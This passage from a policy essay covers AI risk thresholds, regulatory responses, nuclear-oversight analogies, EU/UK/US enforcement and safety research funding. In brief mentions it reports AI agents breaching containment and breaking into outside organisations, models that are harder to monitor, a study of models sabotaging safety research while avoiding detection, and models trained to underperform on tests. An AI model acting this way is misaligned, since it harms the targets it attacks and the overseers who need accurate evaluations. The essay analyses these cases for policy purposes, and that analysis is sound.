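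### Tiers and forecasts

A single threshold means treating a model just above it very differently from one just below it, so many regulators use several levels. British nuclear operators, for example, must reduce any risk between the "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" levels until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Engineers call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable".

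*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting in Oxford where participants tried to design something similar for AI. Each tier would correspond to a given chance of a given amount of harm and have safeguards attached in advance. In one illustration, an 85% chance of trivial harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of trivial harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable.

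The group thinks cybersecurity is the best place to start with numbers. Attacks are common, victims often report them, and small AI-enabled attacks will probably come before large ones, so analysts can correct their estimates as they go. Loss of control has no such record, so for risks like it the group proposed tiers based on scenarios, with the complete disaster as the top tier and partial versions below it. If scenarios are also impractical, they would use capabilities instead.

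Europe's Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, already requires the companies that sign it to define measurable tiers based on capabilities for each main risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Companies may add estimates of risk or evidence about behaviour. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company chooses what counts as acceptable, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company must choose beforehand, so it can't relax the standard when a launch is due.

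The Code also requires companies to forecast, which is unusual. For each risk with tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

Such a forecast is useful because it can be compared with the time needed to respond. Suppose a company gives a 50% chance of reaching the next tier within eight months, and the safeguards for that tier take a year to build. The company is already late, even though every model it has tested is still below the threshold. The Code covers this situation because it requires a company to act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. Over several years, regulators could also compare the forecasts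 with what happened to learn which companies are habitually too optimistic.

### Leaving enough time to respond

If a capability is growing steadily, officials can calculate how early a warning has to come. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, and a response takes 12 months, there is time for 12/3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, and the capability will grow by a factor of:

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

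The threshold therefore has to be about a tenth of the dangerous level. If officials believed models would become dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours (an invented figure), they would need to start work at ten hours. Public models had already reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. At the same pace, they would reach 100 hours in about seven months, which is five months before a response begun that November would be ready.

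The required margin rises quickly with the time a response takes:

| Time needed to respond | Growth if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | about 100 times | 11 times |

A company that can switch on a tested filter within days can set its warning threshold only just below the dangerous level. A legislature that waits for a warning and then takes two years to pass a law would need that warning at a hundredth of the dangerous level, when the evidence would look very weak. Preparing a response in advance is usually easier than detecting a danger that early.

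Gaps between tests add to the delay. If testers examine models every three months, a model could pass the threshold the day after a test, so the delay is up to 15 months and the growth over that time is about 18-fold. If weak elicitation might also make a test understate ability by half, the threshold has to be half as high, at about a thirty-sixth of the dangerous level.

Caputo and colleagues recommend a buffer that grows with the measurement error and with the severity of the tier. The Code requires a safety margin in case the model later improves, tests failed to bring out its full ability, or people get around the safeguards. It gives no figure, so a company could comply on paper with a margin much smaller than these calculations suggest.

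The arithmetic works only if the pace stays the same and "ten times" means something on the scale being used. A time horizon can be divided by ten, although Fithian's analysis showed that equal proportional steps are not equally hard. Dividing a test score by ten makes less sense, because a score can stay near zero for years and then climb from 10% to 80% within a few months. For scores, officials would do better to forecast when models will reach the dangerous level and count back from that date. METR took most of its measurements in software, and models' laboratory skills may not grow as fast.

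An early threshold also produces false alarms, because many models that cross it will be harmless. It therefore makes sense to attach light measures to it, such as more thorough testing and work on safeguards, and to keep burdensome restrictions for a higher threshold.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Whether a restriction is too expensive depends on the loss it might prevent. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss if the disaster happens, e the share of that loss the precaution prevents and p the probability of the disaster without it. The precaution pays for itself, on average, if:

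p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (e × L)

If a precaution costs £50 million and would completely prevent a £1 billion loss, it is worth buying once the probability of the loss exceeds 5%. If it would prevent only half of the loss, the probability has to exceed 10%. Officials don't need to think the loss is likely in either case.

A test's success rate is not this probability. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of simulated attacks. To get from there to p, officials need a risk model, which might look like this:

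- chance that a capable group attempts the attack during the period: 50%
- chance that the group gets past the model's safeguards: 40%
- chance that the attack then succeeds against a real, defended target: 20%

Multiplying the three figures gives a p of 4%, so the fully effective £50 million precaution would not quite be worth buying. The test helps to estimate only the last figure, 20%, which is well below 60% because real targets defend themselves. If better evidence raised it to 30%, p would be 6% and the precaution would be worth buying. Experts could easily disagree by that much, so when p is close to the break-even point, the calculation is mainly useful for choosing which figure to investigate next.

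The baseline risk matters here too. Suppose the chance of the disaster is 6% with the model on sale and would be 2% without it. Withdrawing the model would remove four percentage points of risk, worth £40 million, so it would not be worthwhile if it cost £50 million. Spending the same sum to make the target fully secure would be worthwhile, because it would remove all six points, worth £60 million. Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether to restrict a model, but a government deciding whether to strengthen its hospitals' computers should use total risk.

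The rule leaves out several things that should affect the decision, most importantly whether the harm is irreversible. A company can recover from a £1 billion loss, and everyone can learn from it, but a pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI could not be undone. Under Dutch nuclear rules, when the number of deaths in an accident rises tenfold, the acceptable probability falls a hundredfold, whereas the simple rule would lower it only tenfold. An AI regulator could similarly apply a multiplier to L for irreversible disasters.

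The rule also doesn't account for who bears the loss. Suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the £1 billion loss, and the rest would fall on hospitals and their patients. The £50 million precaution would then be worth its cost to the developer only if the chance of disaster were above 50%, while the break-even point for the public would still be 5%. This is a strong reason not to let companies set their own risk thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the more legitimate choice.

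Finally, C should include the benefits that people lose. A filter that blocks questions about viruses may also slow a vaccine researcher. Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits should count in principle but think nobody can yet measure them well enough to weigh them against the risks.

### The dispute over standards of proof

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about how sure officials must be of p before they act. The argument became heated in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

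That September, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, the best-known case for caution in legislating. They argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, because laws based on a poor understanding of a danger may do more harm than good. They particularly wanted researchers to study marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. But they did not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be, so a reader could take the paper as an argument against banning models or against almost any law.

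Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took a harder line that December. He argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with existing computer systems. His argument has some merit, because existing laws already cover fraud and hacking, and a new rule would impose costs even if the danger it addressed didn't exist.

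Marginal risk is very hard to establish. Even the Massachusetts biology trial could not settle whether AI helped novices, and developers had replaced the models by the time the researchers published. If lawmakers had to wait for a clear answer about current models, they might never be able to act.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the existing evidence is also biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others. A good record can mislead too, because a short run of successes is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, but nine successes in a row can rule out only failure rates above about 28% (at 95% confidence).

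Casper and colleagues also present a 2024 letter against SB 1047 from members of Congress alongside two older statements, and invite readers to guess which is which. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 people who signed the text by Bommasani and colleagues had ties to companies that the text did not disclose.

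These precedents show that an industry can use demands for evidence to delay regulation, but not that everyone who demands evidence is trying to delay regulation. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964, from studies of people who had already fallen ill, that smoking causes lung cancer in men, whereas nobody has comparable data on AI and biological weapons. The undisclosed ties are a fair criticism of the signatories, but they do not make the argument wrong.

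The more useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply is their distinction between substantive and process regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release, while *process* regulation governs how they work, for example by making them keep records. Casper and colleagues concede that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

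They list 15 aims of this kind. Governments would set up AI institutes and keep a register of frontier models. Developers would have to assess risks, let independent outsiders do the same, monitor their models after release, report incidents, and document their security, computing resources and procedures for shutting a model down. Other aims are to protect whistleblowers, label AI-generated content and let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, setting up an AI institute.

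An independent assessment of a frontier model takes scarce experts and a lot of time, and a badly chosen threshold could require one from companies whose models are harmless. Casper and colleagues are therefore too quick to call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the possible harms. They are right, though, that the largest developers had already promised to do much of this voluntarily.

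The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* says that governments may expose citizens to harm if they act too slowly and may design bad policies if they act without enough technical understanding.

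### Where the two sides agree

The two sides are closer on what to do next than they appear in the argument. Bommasani and colleagues also asked for more transparency from developers, reports of harm after release, early-warning tests and possibly a register of capable models, all similar to items on the list of 15. By 2025, many of the same researchers were urging governments to help produce evidence faster by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

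They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible future conditions, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Transformer, an AI newsletter, noted that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" favoured by Karnofsky and others who worry about catastrophe. Under such a commitment, if a model can do X, its developer must have safeguard Y in place. People who disagree about whether models will ever be able to do X can still agree on Y. If the danger never appears, the commitment requires little more than the testing.

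The decision rule explains why the sides can agree on some measures and not on others. Suppose a measure would fully prevent a £1 billion loss. If it costs £1 million, it is justified when the probability of the loss is at least 0.1%, but if it costs £500 million, the probability must be at least 50%. It is therefore reasonable to demand strong evidence for a ban but not for a reporting duty. A £1 million reporting duty that prevented only 5% of the loss would still be justified at a probability of 2%.

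People still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is unclear. Casado would let a developer proceed until someone shows that its model adds to the risk. The EU's Code requires signatories to justify their judgement that the risk is acceptable before they proceed. With a trial as inconclusive as the one in Massachusetts, these two rules could lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

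## Tying a threshold to a legal response

Setting a threshold doesn't oblige anyone to act when a model crosses it. If officials wait until then to choose a response, they will have to negotiate with a company that has already paid for the model and perhaps announced its launch. If-then commitments set the response in advance. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), a primer by Karnofsky, gives the example of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users couldn't easily get that help.

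The full formula Karnofsky uses includes a second promise, to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Without that promise, a company could release the model with half-finished safeguards and say it would complete them later. The promise also gives the company a reason to start work on the safeguards early, because finishing them late would delay sales.

Most existing commitments to act at a risk threshold are company policies, which companies can rewrite, as xAI did in 2025. A legal version would have to name the test, who runs it, the deadline for acting, and someone other than the developer who can require the developer to act.

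People can also get used to things that would once have alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The essay argues that models have since done this or come close, so companies should behave as though they had signed. An obvious weakness is that nobody did sign, and it is easy to pick a trigger after the event. "What looks like deceptive behaviour" is also too vague to enforce, since a contrived laboratory demonstration might count. But the essay illustrates why the wording has to be settled early.

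### How the US regulates nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a system like this since 2000. Reactor operators send it performance data every quarter, and its inspectors check the figures. Each indicator is rated green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* counted 17 indicators covering seven areas of safety and security.

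One of them tracks unplanned *scrams*, sudden shutdowns of a running reactor. Frequent scrams suggest that something is wrong with the equipment or the way people operate it, and each one puts some strain on the safety systems. The indicator covers the previous four quarters:

scrams per 7,000 hours = (unplanned scrams × 7,000) / hours the reactor ran

Seven thousand hours is about 80% of a year, so the result is close to a plain annual count for a reactor that runs most of the time. The cut-offs are:

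| Colour | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer |
| White | More than 3, up to 6 |
| Yellow | More than 6, up to 25 |
| Red | More than 25 |

In 2020 the Callaway reactor in Missouri had three unplanned scrams, which would normally have left it green. But it had run for fewer hours than usual. At 6,500 hours, for instance, three scrams would give a rate of 3.2, just over the threshold. According to GlobalSpec, the regulator told the owner early in 2021 that it had moved the reactor into a category that brings extra inspections and follow-up of repairs. The owner could have looked up that consequence years earlier.

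A table called the action matrix fixes the response. It combines the indicators with the inspectors' own findings, which get the same four colours. In simplified form:

| Results | Response |
|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspections only |
| One or two white | An extra inspection, and checks that the operator has fixed the cause |
| Three white in one area, or one yellow | A broader inspection that looks for common causes |
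| Several yellow, or one red | A very large inspection, usually with formal demands or orders |
| Unacceptable loss of safety margin | The reactor may not operate |

The table's severe rows are rarely needed. GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants* reported that 87 of the 93 units assessed for 2022 were in the top category and the other six were in the next. Senior officials can depart from the table, but they must record why.

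The NRC used two methods to choose the cut-offs. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains that the NRC based the line between green and white on past performance, with 95% of reactors on the green side. The higher lines mostly reflect risk. Several indicators estimate how much unreliable emergency equipment adds to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. For these, the NRC sets the white, yellow and red cut-offs at added chances of 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

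AI regulators can't copy either method yet. Ninety-three reactors provide almost 93 years of operating experience every year, much of it from designs that have changed little in decades. AI developers replace their models within months, and the worst outcomes have never happened. The 95% rule would make little sense for capability scores because it would flag the newest models, which usually score highest. A scram is also easy to recognise and hard to conceal, whereas a model's score depends heavily on how the tester ran the test.

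Two of the nuclear regulator's practices would work well for AI. Some of its indicators have no yellow or red cut-off because, as the NRC manual explains, nobody could tie them directly to risk data. An AI regulator could set no cut-off where it has no basis for one, and assign a named official to decide those cases. The nuclear regulator also withholds the details of security problems from the public to avoid helping attackers. An AI institute could announce that a model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons without publishing the questions the model answered.

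### Responses from mildest to strongest

The action matrix works partly because it has several steps between doing nothing and shutting a reactor. A comparable scale for AI might look like this:

| Response | What the developer must do | Reasonable grounds | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Hand over documents, test results or logs | A surprising score or a credible report of an incident | Staff time |
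| Further testing | Give outside testers access, with safeguards disabled if necessary | The model passes a cheap test, so the test can no longer rule out danger | Some weeks of scarce experts' time |
| Required safeguards | Add filters, monitoring or protection against theft | A realistic test finds the dangerous ability | Blocked questions from legitimate users |
| Restricted release | Sell only to vetted customers, or stay off the market | The ability is clear and the safeguards fail | Lost sales, and lost benefits to the public |
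| Halt | Stop training or running the model, or recall it | Severe harm is likely and nothing milder would prevent it | Very high, particularly if rivals carry on |

The available responses depend on the type of model. A company can switch off a closed model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded, so any restriction on an open-weight model has to come before publication. If the danger arises during training or testing, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, even a restriction on release comes too late.

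Few governments have a legal power to order these things. The position in late 2026 is roughly as follows, leaving aside general laws on matters such as hacking:

| Response | EU | Britain | US federal government | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | Yes | By agreement | By agreement | Developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| Further testing | Yes | By agreement | By agreement | No |
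| Required safeguards | Yes | No | No | Developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Restricted release | Yes | No | Informal pressure only | No |
| Halt | Withdrawal or recall; power over training is in dispute | No | No | No |

### The EU's first enforcement actions

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Article 91* page describes its mildest power, which is to request documents and information. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million.

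The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes the strongest measures. The Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for risk reduction once its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition, only the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Before asking for a measure, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding.

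The Act sets no numerical threshold for using any of these powers. It uses training compute to decide which models face the heaviest duties, but it does not require the Commission to act on any test score.

The closest thing to a trigger is an alert from the scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June. Under *Article 90*, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The panel has to give reasons and describe the facts. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* adds that at least a simple majority of all members must agree to an alert, which would mean 31 votes on a full panel of 60. After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers, but it doesn't have to.

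The Commission started with the mildest step. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative and thinks the AI Office now expects companies to have their paperwork ready. His firm represents such companies, so he has seen the process from their side.

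The Commission's tone soon hardened. On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers needed "to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also raised the possibility of a model recall in extreme cases, which the Commission had not done before in connection with particular incidents.

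OpenAI and Anthropic both volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents inadequate and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

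The scientific panel helped write further questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to disclose every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The containment question should make counts of incidents more complete.

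In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It was also preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to the Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Those investigations may depend on whether the Act applies at all. It exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU has no power over a model until it approaches the market, and an agent that escapes from a test could do a great deal of damage before then.

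Staffing also limits enforcement. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the Commission to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with the stronger measures available to it, up to fines and removal from the market. Building the capacity to verify claims seems more urgent, because a court is unlikely to uphold a recall if the only evidence came from the company that objects to it.

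### Britain's missing powers

AISI has more technical staff than the EU's evaluation unit but no legal right to test a model, as its 17-day loss of access in September showed. If it finds something dangerous, it can tell the developer, ministers and the public, but it can't order the developer to respond.

On 18 November a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), which names ten gaps in Britain's approach. A legal right of access would be a good place for Parliament to start, because the stronger responses all depend on test results. It would also add little burden, since the leading companies already give AISI access most of the time. A right to demand safeguards would be harder to use, because most frontier developers are American and Britain's main leverage over them would be the threat of losing British customers.

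### American state laws and federal bills

California's SB 53 was the first U.S. law on frontier models. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

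In effect, SB 53 turns a company's own if-then commitments into law. This is a good way to avoid writing technical thresholds into a statute. However, a company that promises to delay any model scoring above 40% on some test can be fined for breaking that promise, while a company that promises to "take appropriate measures" probably can't. Company frameworks already contained few numbers, and SB 53 gives companies another reason to leave them out.

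New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing, so the publicity may deter them more than the fine. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

Congress has not yet settled on a national version. The bills under discussion include the FRONTIER Act, which was revised in November, and the draft SAFE AI Act. If the SAFE AI Act passed and models' time horizons kept growing at the pace METR estimates, they would grow about 32-fold before most of the Act's measures applied.

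Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed proposal from within the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. He also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor, though he opposes a general pause.

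The waiting period is an unusual if-then commitment because it would apply whenever a new model was much stronger than the last, without proof that the new model was dangerous. That avoids most of the problems with testing for specific dangers, though somebody would still have to define "much stronger". Two or three months would be enough time for many of the tests that governments now run, but not for a laboratory trial like the one in Massachusetts. At the pace METR has measured, time horizons grow by roughly half to three-quarters in that time, so the delay would be substantial but would hardly freeze progress.

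David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that an established company was asking for rules that would suit it. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic already does much of what Amodei wants to require, and a newer rival would have to build those procedures from nothing. But some parts of the plan would constrain Anthropic at least as much as anyone else. A waiting period, for example, would most hinder the company with the strongest model. Sacks's objection is a better reason to question who should write the thresholds than to reject thresholds altogether.

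### Should the response be automatic?

A legislature could require a set response to a given test result, or let officials decide each time. The EU gives officials discretion at every step, while responses in the American reactor programme are much closer to automatic.

An automatic rule allows a faster response. Four months after the Commission gained its powers, it had sent questions and was reading the answers. Some of this delay was unavoidable because the Commission was investigating an incident whose facts were unclear, and it would have had to do that work even under an automatic rule. But officials who already have a clear test result can also lose months to consultation, lobbying and legal advice.

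Automatic rules are also more credible, because a developer that knows exactly what a score will lead to can budget for the safeguards. If the developer faces only a possible recall, from an office that has so far sent nothing stronger than requests for information, it may well gamble that the recall won't happen. When the decision is left to officials, they will often be tempted to wait for one more test, because the harm from delaying a popular product is immediate and visible, while the disaster they might prevent is uncertain.

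The main danger of an automatic rule is that developers will try to keep their scores below the threshold. If action starts at a 40% success rate, a company whose model scores 38% has a strong reason to stop looking for better prompts and tools. A reactor owner can't do this as easily, because inspectors can check the number of scrams against the plant's records. An automatic rule for AI would therefore need testers whom the developer didn't choose, using tasks it hadn't seen. Even then, a company could train the model to do badly on that type of task, or release a model just below the threshold and improve it afterwards.

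Measurement error is just as serious. If a law had required a halt at a time horizon of 100 hours, whether OpenAI had to stop work on GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how METR chose to count cheating.

Even a fairly good test will produce many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 20% of the safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and 18 safe ones, so two-thirds of the alarms would be false. If the rule sent all 27 to a second, independent test with the same error rates, that test would flag about 8 of the dangerous models and 4 of the safe ones. Roughly 70% of the remaining alarms would then be correct, but the two tests together would miss about two of the ten dangerous models, compared with one for the first test alone.

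That is a strong argument for making further testing automatic and a weaker one for automatic halts. (The second test helps much less if it shares the first one's faults, for example if both allow the model too little computing.)

A temporary hold is a harder case, because it can be worth having even if most alarms are false. Let q be the share of alarms that are correct, D the net weekly harm from leaving a dangerous model on sale, and w the number of weeks officials would otherwise take to act. Let B be the weekly benefit lost by withholding a safe model, and r the number of weeks needed to clear it. An automatic hold does better than waiting for officials if:

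q × D × w > (1 − q) × B × r

With the single test above, q is one-third. Suppose D and B are both £10 million, officials would take 16 weeks, and clearing a safe model takes four. The hold then prevents about £53 million of harm per alarm and costs about £27 million. If clearing a safe model took 12 weeks, the cost would rise to £80 million and the hold would no longer be worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a government should not adopt automatic holds until it has enough testers to clear safe models quickly. A unit of 36 people might struggle to do that if several companies released models in the same month.

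A mixed rule could get most of the benefit of both approaches. Crossing a low threshold would automatically trigger an information request and further tests. Crossing a higher one would trigger a hold of a few weeks, which would expire unless an official extended it and published the reasons. Officials could also lift a hold early if they gave written reasons, much as American nuclear regulators must justify any departure from their table. Only a person could order a recall or a long halt, because no existing test is reliable enough to justify one by itself.

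Open-weight models may need a stricter rule, because nobody can withdraw a model after its developer publishes the parameters. The case for an automatic hold is therefore strongest in the last few weeks before publication.

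## Funding research that reduces or clarifies a risk

Governments can fund research on measurement, which clarifies a risk, and research on mitigation, which reduces it. More reliable tests would make automatic rules less risky, and cheaper safeguards would make those rules less burdensome.

### How each kind changes a rule

Better measurement can justify changing a threshold or strengthen the case for keeping it. In the earlier invented example, a government set its threshold at a 40% success rate in test attacks to keep the added risk below one percentage point. If a study showed that the risk reached that limit only at 55%, the government could raise the threshold and spare the developers of weaker models the cost of safeguards. If a study showed that the true risks were three times the estimates, the government would have to lower the threshold to 20%. A study that only confirmed the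 estimates would still help, because developers would find the threshold harder to challenge in court.

Research can make a safeguard worth requiring by making it cheaper or more effective. Under the decision rule described earlier, a filter that costs £100 million and prevents half of a £1 billion loss is worth requiring only if the loss is at least 20% likely. If researchers found a way to prevent 80% of the loss for £20 million, the break-even chance would fall to 2.5%. A regulator could then justify the requirement on much weaker evidence, even though the danger would be the same.

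Disappointing results are useful too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), whose authors had support from AISI, reports that training a model to behave consistently can entrench bad behaviour. A regulator who had required this technique as soon as it looked promising might have made some models worse.

Research that reduces or clarifies a risk often influences regulation through technical standards, which a law can refer to without describing a test or safeguard in detail. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

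### Ways to pay

A government laboratory can start work quickly, handle secrets and brief ministers directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an in-house AISI project that tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The researchers warn that they might not catch a model inclined to sabotage, since it might wait until it was confident of escaping notice. Their method is therefore a step towards a usable indicator of loss of control, but it can't yet support a threshold.

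Open grants reach people whom a laboratory would be unlikely to hire. AISI's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how incentives and information shape behaviour. One of their questions is whether designers could make an AI system easier to control by choosing what it remembers. However, most applicants for open grants spend time on proposals that fail. A two-stage process reduces this wasted effort because only shortlisted applicants have to write a full proposal.

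Prizes suit problems where success is easy to recognise, because the government pays only for success. The US defence research agency, DARPA, ran a contest for software that finds and repairs security flaws automatically, and awarded $8.5 million to the three winning teams in August 2025. A prize would work less well for a question such as whether AI helps novices make weapons, because the government needs an honest answer whether it is yes or no. Small teams may also be unable to pay for the work before winning. HM Treasury says Britain is setting up a £25 million challenge fund for AI and cybersecurity companies, though such a fund may pay for proposals rather than results.

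Computing credits let researchers run experiments that a university could not afford. They also cost the company that donates them less than their face value, which includes its profit margin. But credits for a company's own model usually let researchers use the model, not examine or retrain it. Public computers are more flexible. The researchers who studied consistency training ran their most demanding experiments on Isambard, a supercomputer in Bristol, and say they could not have done the work without it.

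Access to models costs the government little, and for some studies it matters more than money. A researcher testing for hidden abilities may need to retrain the model, and one studying its reasoning needs to read that reasoning in full. If the model is closed, only its developer can give researchers this access.

### What governments have paid for

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average would be about £450,000 if the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million.

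Most of the Alignment Project's research is on mitigation. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The programme is starting to produce results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), published in September with funding from the project, examines a way of improving a model's behaviour partway through training.

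The AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants fund research on the hospitals, workplaces and infrastructure that use AI. Computer Weekly reported on the £8.5 million scheme when the government announced it in May 2024. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the first 20 recipients, chosen from more than 300 applicants. One University of Nottingham project studies how to investigate AI incidents. Another project, on hazardous industries, involves the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, so its findings could lead to new rules in unusually few steps. Each grant was worth up to £200,000, so the 20 grants took at most £4 million and left over half of the announced sum for follow-on projects and other costs.

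The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £5 million for research on AI security and misuse, in grants of £50,000 to £200,000. On its *Grants* page, the AI Security Institute asks for proposals that would not go ahead without the money, but it lists no recipients for this fund.

The table compares these programmes with some others.

| Programme | Money | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|
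| Alignment Project (Britain and partners) | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | 60 projects in eight countries |
| Systemic safety grants (Britain) | £8.5 million announced | 20 projects, mostly at British universities |
| Challenge Fund (Britain) | £5 million | Universities and non-profits in any country |
| AI Biosecurity Lab (Britain) | £100 million, plus up to £200 million in company credits and support | A new independent non-profit |
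| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Government staff and university researchers |
| CAISI (United States) | About $10 million a year | Government staff |
| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | S$50 million from 2022 | Nanyang Technological University, where it serves as Singapore's AI safety institute |
| AI Safety Fund (companies and philanthropies) | Over $10 million | Outside researchers, including 11 recent grantees |

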